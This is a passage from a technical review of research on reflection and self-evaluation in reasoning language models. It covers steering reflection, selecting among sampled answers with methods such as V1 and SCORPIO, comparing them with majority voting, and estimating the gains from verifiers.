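Whether this trade-off is worthwhile depends on how else the saved tokens could be used. With a 24.5% saving, four shortened traces use about as many tokens as three full ones. Kang and colleagues do not test whether a vote over the four would outperform a vote over the three.

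### Training on traces with more reflection

Models trained on reflective traces do better, which is odd if reflection adds so little at inference. To investigate, Kang and colleagues took traces in which the right answer appeared more than six times and made six versions of each, cut at the first through sixth candidate answers. They trained Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen2.5-7B on each version. Every training set had 28 million tokens, so the set with the shortest traces covered 6,754 problems and the set with the longest only 3,405.

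With traces written by Qwen3-8B, the models trained on six candidates scored 4.05 points higher on average than those trained on one. Better first answers accounted for 3.75 points, and changes after the first answer for 0.3. That 0.3-point gain took about 5,600 more tokens of reflection per trace. With traces from DeepSeek-R1, reflection contributed a larger share of the gain, at 1.15 points compared with 2.65 from first answers.

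Kang and colleagues suggest that the longer traces expose a model to several ways of solving the same problem. Most of the benefit of training on reflection did not come from the models correcting themselves. Adding more examples of correction did not help either. In another experiment, as the share of problems whose training trace contained a correction rose from 0% to 100%, the chance that a wrong candidate was followed by a right one stayed between 3.6% and 5.9%, with no clear trend.

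Reinforcement learning had a similar effect on two models. In a 7-billion-parameter model, it improved first answers by 7.7 points but increased the gain from reflection by only 0.1 points. In a 32-billion-parameter model, the increases were 4.6 and 0.3 points. Both models had already been trained on reasoning traces, so this comparison does not show how a model first learns to reflect.

### Checks made before the first answer

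The candidate method treats everything before the first answer as forward reasoning. If a model miscounts Janet's eggs but corrects the count before multiplying by $2, the method records a correct first answer and no reflection.

Long, Jiang and colleagues (2026) include these earlier checks in *Self-Verification Dilemma*. They used GPT-5 to label each step in traces from four models and to separate rechecks of an existing result from changes of strategy. About 85% to 95% of the rechecks confirmed the result, and the other 5% to 15% found an error. That share is higher than the 2% of transitions that were corrective, but the two figures aren't directly comparable because one counts rechecks and the other counts transitions.

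Long and colleagues also blocked rechecks as they began, by inserting a sentence such as "This result does not require further checking, let me proceed to the next step." Blocking every detected recheck shortened the traces by 11% to 13%, but average accuracy fell by 1.4 points for Qwen3-8B, 1.7 for QwQ-32B (another reasoning model from the Qwen developers) and 2.5 for a 7-billion-parameter DeepSeek model. A selective version blocked a recheck only if more than 80% of 30 similar past rechecks had been unnecessary. It saved 8% to 9% of tokens, and accuracy rose by 0.5 points for Qwen3-8B and 0.6 for QwQ-32B but fell by 0.9 for the DeepSeek model. Evidently, some rechecks improve accuracy, though many only add length.

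Other evidence suggests that early checks are more effective. *FoE* (2026) inserted prompts signalling an error into a model's trace. During the first solution, 67.1% of the responses were true corrections, but in later solutions false corrections and refusals to correct dominated. Because the prompt announced the error, this experiment measures the model's ability to repair mistakes but not to find them.

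A model may also be able to answer before it states a candidate. In *Thinking Past the Answer*, Caldarella, Talon and colleagues (2026) cut traces at every line break and made the model answer at each cut. On AI2D, a set of questions about diagrams, VL-Rethinker scored 83.6% with full traces and would have scored 90.7% by stopping at the first point where the forced answer was right. Identifying that point requires the answer key, and every cut gives the model another attempt, so 90.7% is a ceiling, like pass@N. Some early answers to multiple-choice questions will also be lucky guesses. Caldarella and colleagues reply that models lost a right answer more often on free-form questions (24%) than on multiple-choice ones (11%), but free-form questions may also be harder.

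### Turning reflection up and down

Comparing traces with more and less reflection cannot show whether reflection helps, because models tend to reflect more on problems they find hard. In *The Illusion of Insight in Reasoning Models*, d'Aliberti and Horta Ribeiro (2026) looked for mid-trace changes of strategy. On MATH-500, a 1.5-billion-parameter model was 18.4 points less accurate when its trace contained such a change. Controlling for the problem and the sampling temperature reduced the gap to 8.3 points. The remaining gap could arise because a model changes strategy when an attempt is already going badly.

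Yan and colleagues therefore change the amount of reflection on the same problems. They do this through the model's activations, the lists of numbers that each layer computes for each token. First they split traces at blank lines and label a step as reflection if it contains "wait", "let me check", "double-check" or "alternatively". At each layer, they average the activations at the first token of the reflection steps and subtract the average for the other steps. The result is a direction d. During inference, they change the activation z at the start of each new step to

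z + λd.

A negative λ suppresses reflection and a positive one promotes it. The table compares λ = −0.96 and λ = +0.48 with the unsteered model. Each figure is an average over ten runs. The 8B and 14B models were trained on DeepSeek-R1's traces.

| Model and benchmark | Unsteered accuracy | Suppressed: accuracy (points) | Suppressed: tokens | Promoted: accuracy (points) | Promoted: tokens |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
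| Llama-8B, GSM8K | 90.1% | −1.8 | −49% | +0.2 | +124% |
| Qwen-14B, GSM8K | 95.2% | −0.1 | −43% | −0.3 | +185% |
| QwQ-32B, GSM8K | 96.5% | −0.1 | −32% | −0.1 | +52% |
| Llama-8B, MATH-500 | 86.0% | −3.8 | −32% | +0.9 | +50% |
| Qwen-14B, MATH-500 | 91.4% | −2.2 | −32% | +0.4 | +75% |
| QwQ-32B, MATH-500 | 93.1% | −0.3 | −21% | 0.0 | +33% |

Suppressing reflection in QwQ-32B changed the length of its reasoning but barely affected accuracy. The Llama model lost accuracy on both benchmarks, and the 14B model lost accuracy only on MATH-500. On a set of high-school computer science questions, the Llama model lost 7.7 points, while the two larger models' scores barely changed. Promoting reflection used far more tokens and gained less than a point in every setting shown.

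The losses also depended on difficulty. Yan and colleagues grouped the MATH-500 questions by how often the unsteered Llama model solved them. Suppression lowered accuracy by 6.8 points on the 41 medium questions, 3.2 on the 399 easy ones and 0.2 on the 60 hard ones. The easy questions still account for about four fifths of the total loss because there are so many of them.

These changes may not come from reflection alone. In a DeepSeek-trained 7B model on GSM8K, suppression removed 372 reflection tokens and 337 other tokens per trace. Some of those other tokens were reflection that the keyword labels missed, since the labels caught only 59% of the reflection steps that an LLM judge identified. But the intervention may also shorten ordinary reasoning, which could be what lowers accuracy.

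Hu, Wen and colleagues (2026), in *Reflection Steering*, try to reduce this problem. They argue that a simple difference of averages mixes reflection with general reasoning, so they remove the part of the direction that points along the average activation of all the steps. They then shrink only the component of each activation that lies along the remaining direction. On MATH-500, this cut Qwen3-30B-A3B's token use by 21.8% and lowered accuracy by 0.1 points. They used the first 150 questions to find the direction, but the other 350 gave a similar result (23.4% fewer tokens and +0.1 points). They chose the steering strength after seeing results, so the reported savings may be too high.

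A token limit can make suppressing reflection look like an improvement in reasoning. In *Reliable Control-Point Selection for Steering Reasoning in Large Language Models* (2026), steering against reflection raised accuracy on MATH-500 from 60.8% to 78.4%. Each response was limited to 4,096 tokens, and steering shortened the average response from 1,547 words to 1,008. Many of the extra correct answers may have come from responses that now finished within the limit.

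### Removing the question or planting an answer

Dang, Li and colleagues (2025), in *The First Impression Problem*, ask why models keep reflecting after reaching an answer. They propose that a model forms a guess as soon as it reads the question, and reflects more if its reasoning disagrees with that guess. To measure the guess, they had each model answer 64 times without reasoning. Traces were 21% to 43% longer for the half of the questions whose guesses were further from the reasoned answer.

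In a causal test, the question was deleted from the prompt as soon as a 14B model reached its first answer, and the model was then allowed to continue.

| Benchmark | Accuracy with question | Accuracy after removal | Reduction in tokens after the first answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Letter counting, English | 93.8% | 93.2% | 31.1% |
| Letter counting, Chinese | 73.4% | 72.9% | 35.8% |
| KnowLogic (logic puzzles) | 27.2% | 29.3% | 33.1% |
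| AIME 2024 | 63.3% | 66.7% | 53.5% |
| AIME 2025 | 36.7% | 46.7% | 34.3% |

The length clearly changed, but there is little evidence that accuracy did. The two AIME gains amount to one and three questions out of 30. Dang and colleagues attribute the improvements on the harder tasks mainly to traces that would otherwise have repeated the same text until they reached the length limit. The test also does not isolate the effect of the initial guess, because a model without access to the question has less to check its answer against.

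Their second experiment changes the guess itself. They trained the model on short statements giving either right or wrong answers to the letter-counting questions, with statements about other questions as a control. Training on wrong answers lengthened the traces from 356 to 455 tokens and lowered accuracy from 89.5% to 83.4%. Training on right answers shortened them from 601 to 412 tokens and raised accuracy from 67.0% to 76.6%. The changes in accuracy are little evidence about reflection, since the training supplied the answers. The changes in length are better evidence that a conflicting guess prompts more checking.

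### "Aha moments" in models that read images

An "aha moment" is a point where a model says it has made a mistake and starts again. *Aha Moment Revisited* (Wu, Li and colleagues, 2025) concludes that these moments do not improve the accuracy of vision-language models, which take images as well as text. Wu and colleagues used an LLM judge to label the outputs that contained backtracking or verification, then calculated how often those outputs were right. However, they did not switch the behaviour on or off, or measure whether it made the outputs longer.

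The comparison gives mixed results. With majority voting, VL-Rethinker's labelled outputs were right 65.5% of the time, against 61.9% for all its answers on GeoQA, a set of geometry problems. With another decoding method, R1-VL-2B's labelled outputs were right less often than its answers overall (28.1% against 31.0%). These comparisons are valid only if the labelled outputs also come from GeoQA. The paper reports only each model's best result across decoding methods, which favours the labelled outputs. Even without that bias, the comparison would show only a correlation, confounded by difficulty as in text-only models.

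Wu and colleagues varied only how an answer was chosen from several finished outputs. In 19 of 20 settings, which covered five models, two benchmarks, and four or eight samples, a majority vote was more accurate than letting the model pick its best answer. They also withheld the image while the model was picking, and report that it sometimes picked better without it. Withholding the image raised accuracy in 10 of the 20 settings, lowered it in 9, and made no difference in one. A model that relied on the image to verify its answers should have done consistently worse without it.

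## Testing self-evaluation as a way to choose among answers

On Terminal-Bench 4.0, a benchmark of long command-line tasks, AI agents solve far more tasks in five attempts than in one. *On the Limits of Test-Time Compute for Self-Evaluation* (Buvanesh, Rouissi and colleagues, 2026) uses leaderboard figures in which going from pass@1 to pass@5 adds 13.0 percentage points for OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra and 20.9 for Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1. Time limits probably explain little of this gap, since the maintainers allow eight hours per attempt and say that leading models rarely run out of time. Newer models also still fail often, and the highest score for the benchmark in Artificial Analysis' *All evaluations* is 67.2%, from Kimi K3.1 Pro.

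An agent that makes five attempts still has to submit one of them. Pass@5 is the highest score it can reach by choosing well, so selection can add at most 13.0 points over a random pick for GPT-6 Astra and 20.9 for Fable 5.1. Selection can also do worse than a random pick. In the worst case, the agent would choose a failed attempt whenever there was one, and so solve only the tasks on which all five attempts succeed.

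Selection is a cleaner test of self-evaluation than revision because the candidates stay fixed, so any gain cannot come from a second draft. But the gap to pass@N can overstate what a good judge could achieve. *Selecting or Solving?* (2026) studies video questions, including those in Video-Holmes, a benchmark with six options per question. A single sample from Qwen3.5-27B was right 55.6% of the time, and eight samples included the right answer 78.8% of the time. Eight random guesses would include it 1 − (5/6)^8 = 76.7% of the time. Some of the model's right answers are probably lucky guesses, and a judge would find no good grounds in their reasoning for picking them. Lucky successes should be much rarer on command-line tasks.

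### Scoring answers alone, in pairs and in groups

The simplest method is to have the model score each candidate separately from 1 to 10 and pick the one with the highest score. This often fails because of score saturation, where nearly every answer gets a top score. In an example from *V1* (Singh, Li and colleagues, 2026), Qwen3-4B-Instruct wrote 16 programs for one problem, four of them correct. It gave 12 of the 16 a score of 10 and picked one that was too slow for large inputs. Even if all four correct programs were among those 12, a random choice between them would be right only a third of the time, compared with a quarter for a random choice from all 16.

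A finer scale can break such ties. *LLM-as-a-Verifier* (Kwok, Li and colleagues, 2026) scores an answer by averaging the possible marks, weighted by the probability the model gives each one. If a model would write 5 with probability 0.6 and 4 with probability 0.4, the score is 4.6. In one test, Gemini 2.5 Flash compared a correct and an incorrect attempt at speeding up a database query 100 times. With whole marks from 1 to 5, it tied the two attempts 88 times and preferred the correct one 12 times. With averaged marks, it never tied them and preferred the correct one 69 times. Breaking the 88 ties by coin toss would have favoured the correct attempt about 56 times in total, so the probabilities did contain extra information. Gemini was judging another model's work, so this is evidence about judges in general and not about self-evaluation.

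V1 has the model mark two of its own solutions side by side. Comparing all pairs of 16 solutions would take 120 calls, so V1 first compares each solution at least twice, then runs a chess-style tournament, repeatedly sorting the solutions by current score and pairing close neighbours. A solution's score is its win rate, with each comparison weighted by the difference in marks divided by 9, subject to a small minimum weight for near-ties. A solution that wins one comparison 9–3 and loses another 6–7 has weights of 0.67 and 0.11, so its score is 0.67/0.78 = 0.86, compared with an unweighted win rate of 0.5.

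With 16 candidates per problem, V1 did better than marking each solution separately. On CodeContests, a set of 165 programming problems, it raised the accuracy of GPT-OSS-20B, an open-weight OpenAI model, from 66.1% to 73.3%. On HMMT, a mathematics competition, it added 10.0 points, or three problems out of 30. V1 used more judging calls in these comparisons. When each method had 64 calls in total, Qwen3-4B-Instruct averaged about 45% on programming problems when judging solutions in pairs and about 33% when marking them separately. This comparison still slightly favours pairs, because each pairwise call covers two solutions.

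Side-by-side comparison can also favor the worse answer. For one bug in Django, a web framework, scoring each patch separately led to the choice of a short, correct patch. V1's side-by-side comparison instead favored a longer patch that changed two files and introduced new faults. Singh and colleagues suggest that a complex patch can look more thorough next to a simple one.

Buvanesh and colleagues extend the comparison to groups with SCORPIO (Scoring Candidates Over Random Partitions). The method randomly divides the candidates into groups, usually of four, and has the model score every member of a group in one call. It repeats this with new random groups, averages each candidate's scores and returns the candidate with the highest average. With groups of four, a round for 128 candidates takes 32 calls instead of 128 to score each one separately.

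Seeing other answers can change the model's judgement. One HMMT problem asks for the smallest possible product of three positive numbers that satisfy certain equations. The answer is 1/576, but many of GPT-OSS-20B's solutions assumed that all three numbers were greater than 1 and arrived at 576. Buvanesh and colleagues had the model mark one of these wrong solutions 20 times on its own and 20 times in random groups of four. On its own, the solution got 10 out of 10 in 19 of the 20 trials and averaged 9.95. In groups, it got a 1 or a 2 in 17 of the 20 trials and averaged 2.60. In one group, three solutions gave 576 and one gave 1/576. The model identified the disagreement, checked whether the numbers could be less than 1, and gave the three matching solutions a 1 and the correct one a 10.

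### What repeated scoring can and cannot repair

Buvanesh and colleagues measure how well a model ranks its own answers by pairing each wrong answer with each right answer to the same question. The ranking error is the share of these pairs in which the wrong answer scores at least as high as the right one. Ties count as errors, so score saturation raises the ranking error.

Marks vary between runs, so each pair has some probability p of coming out in the wrong order. Let Z be 1 when that happens and 0 otherwise. The pair's expected error is E[Z] = p. The variance of Z is E[Z²] − (E[Z])², and since Z is always 0 or 1, Z² equals Z. The variance is therefore p − p², or p(1 − p). Rearranging gives

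p = p² + p(1 − p).

The term p² is the squared bias, the squared distance between the average outcome p and the ideal outcome of 0. The variance, p(1 − p), measures how much the order changes from run to run. A pair with p = 0.1 has a squared bias of 0.01 and a variance of 0.09, so its error is mostly inconsistency. With p = 0.9, the variance is the same but the squared bias is 0.81, because the model nearly always picks the wrong answer. Averaging each term over all pairs splits the ranking error of the whole pool into squared bias and variance.

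Suppose a model compares the two answers in a pair several times, independently, and a majority vote decides their order. The effect of this repetition depends on whether p is below or above one half. The table shows this for one pair with p = 0.4 and another with p = 0.6.

| Votes per pair | Chance of wrong order, p = 0.4 | Chance of wrong order, p = 0.6 | Average error | Average squared bias | Average variance |
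|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.40 | 0.60 | 0.50 | 0.26 | 0.24 |
| 5 | 0.32 | 0.68 | 0.50 | 0.28 | 0.22 |
| 25 | 0.15 | 0.85 | 0.50 | 0.37 | 0.13 |
| 101 | 0.02 | 0.98 | 0.50 | 0.48 | 0.02 |

With more votes, the error on the first pair tends to 0 and the error on the second tends to 1. The ranking becomes much more consistent, but the average error does not change, because the increase on the second pair cancels the decrease on the first. Repeated voting lowers the average error of a whole pool only if the total decrease in error on some pairs is larger than the total increase on others.

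SCORPIO averages marks instead of counting votes, so the answer with the higher average mark wins. More rounds of marking would not have exposed the answer of 576, which already averaged 9.95 out of 10. Placing it beside other answers exposed it by lowering its average. The table also shows that some of the squared bias at a small budget is temporary. For the pair with p = 0.4, squared bias starts at 0.16 and disappears as votes accumulate. In a pool with many such pairs, bias falls at first and then levels off, as Buvanesh and colleagues observed.

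### How much of the gap SCORPIO closed

Buvanesh and colleagues had Qwen3.5-4B and GPT-OSS-20B each choose among 128 of their own answers per question. The questions came from HMMT, 100 Reasoning Gym puzzles, and 131 LiveCodeBench programming problems. They compared SCORPIO with V1 and with marking each answer separately. They limited judging to the compute needed to mark every answer separately three times, and averaged the results over 20 runs.

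On HMMT and the puzzles, SCORPIO's best accuracy was 2 to 7 points higher than the stronger alternative's. It also matched the alternative's best accuracy with 17% to 41% less total compute. On LiveCodeBench, the three methods reached similar peak accuracy, though SCORPIO needed 18% less compute to reach it with GPT-OSS-20B.

Across the six combinations of model and benchmark, SCORPIO still scored an average of 14.3 points below pass@128. Adding candidates does not close this gap, because pass@N rises faster than the accuracy of the selected answers. When GPT-OSS-20B used V1 on LiveCodeBench, the gap grew from about 5 points with 8 candidates to about 11 with 128. A stronger model, Gemini 3.1 Pro, levelled off about 9 points below pass@8 when it used SCORPIO on an earlier version of Terminal-Bench.

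A model that misranks few pairs of answers can still often select a wrong one. If only one of 128 answers is right and the model ranks 2% of the wrong answers above it, two or three wrong answers outrank the right one, and the selector returns one of them.

More rounds of scoring mostly reduced variance. From round 10 to round 20 of SCORPIO, variance fell by 19% to 28%, while squared bias changed by at most 8%. By round 20, bias made up 66% to 87% of the ranking error. Buvanesh and colleagues fitted the curve a + b/√M to the variance, where M is the number of rounds and a is the value the variance approaches as M grows. They estimate that bias would account for 91% to 99% of the error as compute grows.

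That percentage is a poor measure of how good the judge is. With enough independent rounds, almost every pair settles into a fixed order, so nearly all of the remaining error must be bias, whether that error is large or small. The size of the error is more informative. When Qwen3.5-4B judged its own answers, the ranking error after 20 rounds was still 0.17 on HMMT and 0.23 on LiveCodeBench. When GPT-OSS-20B judged the same answers, the error was 0.07 and 0.13, so it was possible to recognise the right answers.

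A model may misjudge its own answer because of the same misconception that produced it. Lu, Teehan and colleagues (2025), in *When Does Verification Pay Off?*, found some support for this in a study of 37 models on nine benchmarks. Models that solved more problems were more likely to accept their own wrong answers, and judging their own work produced smaller gains than judging work from other model families. Lu and colleagues also suggest that some models have less to gain from a separate check because they already check while solving. Phrases such as "let me check" appeared in 96% of solutions from Qwen3 and 73% from DeepSeek's reasoning models, but in only 1% to 2% from the older Llama 3 and Qwen2.5.

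The evidence on how to pair candidates is mixed. Singh and colleagues found that the V1 tournament beat random pairing on LiveCodeBench, 76.3% to 72.5%, a difference of five problems out of 131. Buvanesh and colleagues used the same model and benchmark and found that random pairing reduced variance faster. V1 had less bias, but at larger budgets random pairing gave a similar or lower ranking error. The five-problem difference could be due to chance, so there is little reason to prefer the more complicated tournament.

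### Comparing the choice with a vote on the same samples

A selector that beats a random pick may still do worse than a majority vote, which needs no further model calls. The selector may also be using answer frequency without being instructed to. Four answers drawn at random from a pool give a rough indication of which answers are common in it, and a model that scores them together can favour the one that appears most often.

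A study of selection should therefore report a majority vote on the same samples wherever answers can be matched to one another. Mirzaei did this with eight samples and found that voting did at least as well as judging. *Verification Beats Voting, If the Verifier Is Stronger* (Agrawal, Sharma and colleagues, 2026) and *Selecting or Solving?* also report a vote, but the papers on V1 and SCORPIO do not include one in their results.

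| Study | Judge | Difference from the vote, in points |
|---|---|---|
| Singh and colleagues (V1) | The solver | No figure |
| Buvanesh and colleagues (SCORPIO) | The solver | No figure |
| Kwok and colleagues | A different model | No figure; most tasks allow no simple vote |
| Agrawal and colleagues, three mathematics benchmarks | The solver | −3.3, −2.3, −2.2 |
| Agrawal and colleagues, same samples | A stronger model | +5.0, +5.9, +3.5 |
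| *Selecting or Solving?*, Video-Holmes | The solver | +0.05 |
| *Selecting or Solving?*, same samples | A stronger model | +3.1 |

Singh and colleagues say in a footnote that voting is less general because it works only when answers are objective. That is a fair reason to omit it for programs, but their mathematics benchmarks, AIME and HMMT, have short answers that are easy to count. A vote at equal compute would also use more samples, since V1 can make 48 calls to judge 16 candidates, and the same compute could generate roughly 48 more solutions if the calls were of similar length.

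Buvanesh and colleagues discuss voting on only one problem, whose answer is 1/576. Of the 128 solutions, 45 were right and 67 gave the same wrong answer, so a vote would have chosen the wrong answer. The closest they come to a general comparison is a separate experiment on AIME 2024, in which SCORPIO also discarded weak solutions before they were finished. Its peak accuracy was similar to that of DeepConf, which takes a vote weighted by the model's confidence. The gains on HMMT show that SCORPIO is a better way to organise self-evaluation, but they don't show that self-evaluation works better than voting.

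Agrawal and colleagues show why it is hard for a judge to improve on a majority vote. Three small models each wrote four solutions per problem, and the judge saw each distinct answer once, without its vote count. On development problems from GSM8K, answers with three of the four votes were right 77.8% of the time (odds of about 3.5 to 1), and answers with one vote were right 9.7% of the time (about 0.107 to 1). A judge's approval multiplies an answer's odds by the approval's likelihood ratio, which is the true-accept rate divided by the false-accept rate. To overturn a 3–1 vote, the approval must therefore have a likelihood ratio above about 3.5/0.107, or roughly 32.

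When the small models judged their own answers, the ratio on GSM8K was only 1.6. Approval raised a one-vote answer's odds of being correct from 0.107 to 0.17, so an approved answer was still right only about 15% of the time. Acting on these verdicts corrected 18 wrong answers but replaced 57 correct ones with wrong ones. The stronger judge, gpt-oss-120b, had a ratio of 47.5, and acting on its verdicts corrected 61 answers and made 2 wrong. That judge had also helped approve the altered problems that made up half of each benchmark, which may have favored it, but it also beat the vote on the unaltered problems, by 3.8, 6.7 and 2.8 points.

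Judging can beat voting only when the right answer is among the samples but didn't get the most votes. *Inverse Reasoning Models for Efficient Post-Training and Verification from Answer-Only Data* (2026) therefore separates prompts by whether right answers were a minority of the samples. When right answers were the majority, voting was nearly perfect and a trained verifier added nothing. If a study includes many easy questions, overall accuracy alone can fail to show that a judge is useful.

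A judge can beat the vote without evaluating the candidates, by solving the question itself and picking whichever candidate matches its own answer. *Selecting or Solving?* tests for this by asking the same judge to answer without seeing the candidates. On TempCompass, another set of video questions, Muse Spark 1.1 beat the vote by 7.9 points when it chose among Qwen's answers. It scored 1.1 points higher than that when it answered without seeing them, so using Muse Spark directly would have been simpler.

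The control gives a different result when Qwen3.5-27B judges its own answers. On Video-Holmes, the model was right 27.7% of the time without the candidates and about 59% with them. The vote on the same samples got only one fewer question right out of 1,837, so the model could have done nearly as well by always picking the most common answer. The score without candidates was unusually low, perhaps because the model answered directly from fewer video frames instead of reasoning step by step.

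A simple vote is not available for programs, so the natural baseline is a random or first candidate. On SWE-bench Lite, a set of 300 real software issues, Gemini 2.5 Flash wrote eight patches for each issue and judged them without running any code. The first patch resolved 26.3% of the issues, the patch with the best single mark 28.3%, and V1's choice 33.3%. On hard LiveCodeBench problems, V1 raised GPT-OSS-20B's accuracy from 40.2% for a single attempt to 63.9%. A gain that large means the model's marks contain information about which programs work. That information could come from finding faults or from favouring programs that resemble the model's usual solution. Running the candidates on the same inputs and voting on their outputs would help distinguish these explanations.

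## Changing the quality of self-evaluation to see whether the gain follows

If self-evaluation causes a pipeline's gain, the gain should rise and fall with the quality of the self-evaluation. Experimenters can test this by replacing the model's verdicts with random ones or with correct ones from an answer key. They can also train the evaluator while leaving the generator, the model that writes the answers, unchanged, or compare models that differ in how well they judge their own answers.

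Comparing models is the easiest way to vary the quality of self-evaluation, but general competence confounds the comparison. A model that judges answers well usually also solves more problems at the first attempt, revises better and follows instructions more reliably, and any of these can change the gain.

### The expected gain from one retry

A simplified self-evaluation filter gives a prediction to compare with experiments. Suppose a model answers correctly with probability a and then judges its answer. It accepts right answers at the true-accept rate t and wrong ones at the false-accept rate f. If the model accepts its answer, the pipeline returns it. If the model rejects it, the model tries once more from scratch, and the pipeline returns the new answer unchecked.

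The final answer can be right in three ways. The model can accept a right first answer (probability a × t), reject a right answer and then get the question right again (a(1 − t) × a), or reject a wrong answer and get the question right the second time ((1 − a)(1 − f) × a). Adding these and subtracting the initial accuracy a leaves

gain = a(1 − a)(t − f).

If a = 0.6, t = 0.9 and f = 0.6, then of 100 first answers, 60 are right and 40 are wrong. The model rejects 6 of the right answers and 16 of the wrong ones, and 60% of the retries succeed. The retries therefore correct 9.6 wrong answers and replace 2.4 right answers with wrong ones, for a gain of 7.2 percentage points, which matches 0.6 × 0.4 × 0.3. A majority vote over three attempts would gain 4.8 points if all wrong attempts gave the same answer.

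If the model rejects answers at random, t equals f and the gain is zero, however many it rejects. With perfect verdicts (t = 1 and f = 0), the gain is a(1 − a), or 24 points here. That raises accuracy to 84%, which is pass@2.

The formula is derived from assumptions that real pipelines only approximate. These are that the retry is independent of the first attempt and equally likely to succeed, that the verdict depends only on whether the answer is right, and that all questions are equally hard.

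A better second prompt violates the first assumption. If it raised the success rate of retries from 0.6 to 0.7, retrying a random 22% of answers would add 2.2 points without any self-evaluation. Showing the model its rejected answer can lower the success rate of retries.

The expected gain also depends on how difficulty varies across questions. If the model solves a question with probability p, the expected gain on that question is p(1 − p)(t − f). This is zero when p is 0 or 1, since a retry then gives the same result as the first attempt. Suppose the model always solves half the questions and solves the other half a fifth of the time. Its accuracy is again 60%, but the expected gain falls from 7.2 points to 2.4 points (half of 0.2 × 0.8 × 0.3).

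Differences of this size occur in practice. In *Sample, Mix, or Verify?* (Iyengar, 2026), Llama-3-8B was right on an average of 27% of its attempts at 128 MATH problems. If the problems had been equally hard, ten attempts would have included a right answer 96% of the time. The measured solve rates give 61%, because the model almost never solved 44 of the problems. A single retry with perfect verdicts would gain 19.7 points if all the problems were equally hard, but at most 15.9 points if the model never solved those 44.

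If the pipeline instead retries until the model accepts an answer, accuracy approaches the precision of the verdicts, the share of accepted answers that are right. In the worked example, precision is 0.54/0.78, or 69.2%. Lu and colleagues call precision minus initial accuracy the verifier gain. Here it is 9.2 points, which equals the one-retry gain divided by the acceptance rate of 0.78. They compared the verifier gain with the improvement from actual retries for 144 solver-verifier pairs, and it predicted the improvement better with ten attempts than with three.

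The accept rates t and f have to come from a fair sample of answers. In *Can Large Language Models Really Improve by Self-critiquing Their Own Plans?* (2023), a model accepted 54 of 55 valid plans for stacking blocks and 38 of 45 invalid ones. These counts don't give reliable values for t and f because they cover only the final plans of a loop that ran until the model accepted a plan or 15 rounds had passed, so most plans were in the sample because the model had accepted them. Still, 38 of the 92 accepted plans were invalid. To use the retry formula, an experimenter should record the verdict on every first answer, before any retry.

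### Replacing the verdicts with random or true ones

A random evaluator should reject as many answers as the real one, or the two pipelines will make different numbers of retries. Shuffling the model's verdicts among the questions is the simplest way to ensure this. If the gain remains after shuffling, accurate verdicts did not cause it. In Nemkova and Indukuri's forecasting study, about half of the gain remained with random diagnoses.

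Giving a pipeline true verdicts shows how much the rest of it could achieve with a perfect evaluator. *Structure Enables Effective Self-Localization of Errors in LLMs* (2026) tested this by telling three Llama models whenever an answer was wrong, but not where the error was. The table gives results for Token-ICS, one of the paper's two correction methods.

| Model and benchmark | First answer | Correction with true verdicts | Vote over ten samples |
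|---|---|---|---|
| 3B, AIME | 8% | 14% | 15% |
| 8B, AIME | 9% | 20% | 21% |
| 70B, AIME | 45% | 58% | 58% |
| 3B, GPQA | 17% | 39% | 23% |
| 8B, GPQA | 21% | 61% | 31% |
| 70B, GPQA | 52% | 69% | 56% |

On AIME, correction with true verdicts did no better than a vote, which needs no answer key. The other method, Thought-ICS, did somewhat better, reaching 22% with the 3B model and 25% with the 8B model. The gains on GPQA were much larger, but its questions have four options, so a model can eliminate each option it learns is wrong. The two smaller models also started below the 25% expected from guessing, perhaps because the scoring program couldn't read some of their first answers.

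Correct verdicts can also make critique unnecessary. *On the Self-Verification Limitations of Large Language Models* (2024) found that self-critique often lowered accuracy on hard reasoning and planning tasks, while a sound external verifier raised it. With that verifier, the model could perform well without any critique by making many guesses, from which the verifier could pick a correct one.

### Training the verifier while the generator stays fixed

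In *Self-Trained Verification for Training- and Test-Time Self-Improvement*, Wu and Raghunathan (2026) improved the verifier without changing the generator. The generator, Qwen3-8B, writes a solution. The verifier accepts or rejects it and gives feedback, and the generator revises any rejected solution. On the mathematics problems, this loop ran for up to 20 rounds.

The verifier also starts as Qwen3-8B. During training, one copy of the model acts as the teacher. It sees a problem, an attempted solution and the reference solution, which makes errors easier to find. A second copy sees only the problem and the attempt, and learns to assign its own reviews the same probabilities the teacher would. It also earns a reward for each correct verdict. The trained verifier doesn't see a reference solution at test time.

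Wu and Raghunathan used questions that are difficult for Qwen3-8B. In trial attempts, the model never solved the "Hardest" questions and solved the "Hard" ones less than a fifth of the time. The table shows accuracy on SciKnowEval, a science benchmark.

| System | Hardest | Hard |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B, no verification | 1.5% | 11.5% |
| Qwen3-8B with untrained self-verification | 2.1% | 11.4% |
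| Qwen3-8B with the trained verifier | 21.0% | 42.4% |
| Qwen3-32B, no verification | 8.9% | 25.1% |
| Qwen3-235B, no verification | 8.0% | 23.6% |

Untrained self-verification had almost no effect, while the trained verifier greatly raised accuracy with the same generator. The improvement was smaller on mathematics, where accuracy on the Hard problems rose from 20.6% with the untrained verifier to 27.4% with the trained one.

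Better verdicts alone probably did not produce the whole science result. If the verifier only accepted or rejected independent attempts, accuracy could not exceed its precision. Raising accuracy from 1.5% to 21.0% would then require a verifier at least 17 times as likely to accept a right answer as a wrong one. Useful feedback lowers this requirement by making each new attempt more likely to succeed.

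On the mathematics problems, Wu and Raghunathan also trained a verifier only to give correct verdicts, and this helped little. They do not report its true-accept and false-accept rates, so the training may have barely improved the verdicts. Training the verifier to copy the teacher's reviews, or rewarding feedback that GPT-5.2 rated highly, also had little or no effect.

To isolate the effect of the feedback, they then replaced the verifier's verdicts with true ones. In the baseline, the generator was told only that its solution appeared to be incorrect. Adding the untrained verifier's feedback raised accuracy on the Hard problems by 5.2 points, and using the trained verifier's feedback instead added another 3.2. So the untrained verifier's feedback was useful when the verdict was right, which suggests that wrong verdicts were a large part of its problem.

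The untrained verifier contradicted itself in some of its reviews. In one problem, the task is to count the triples of whole numbers from 1 to 5 that satisfy a divisibility condition, and the correct answer is 48. The untrained verifier rejected a solution that gave 54, then calculated 54 itself and concluded that the solution was right. The trained verifier's reviews could be faulty too. It correctly rejected a solution to a problem about a slow watch, but said the error was the elapsed time of 140 hours, then calculated the correct time as 140 hours.

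Wu and Raghunathan's resampling test gives the best evidence about verdicts. The generator makes several independent attempts and the pipeline returns one that the verifier accepts, so the generator gets no feedback. The trained verifier raised accuracy for all three generators tested. With the same number of attempts, revision beat resampling for two of them. The exception was a generator trained with reinforcement learning only to improve its first answers.

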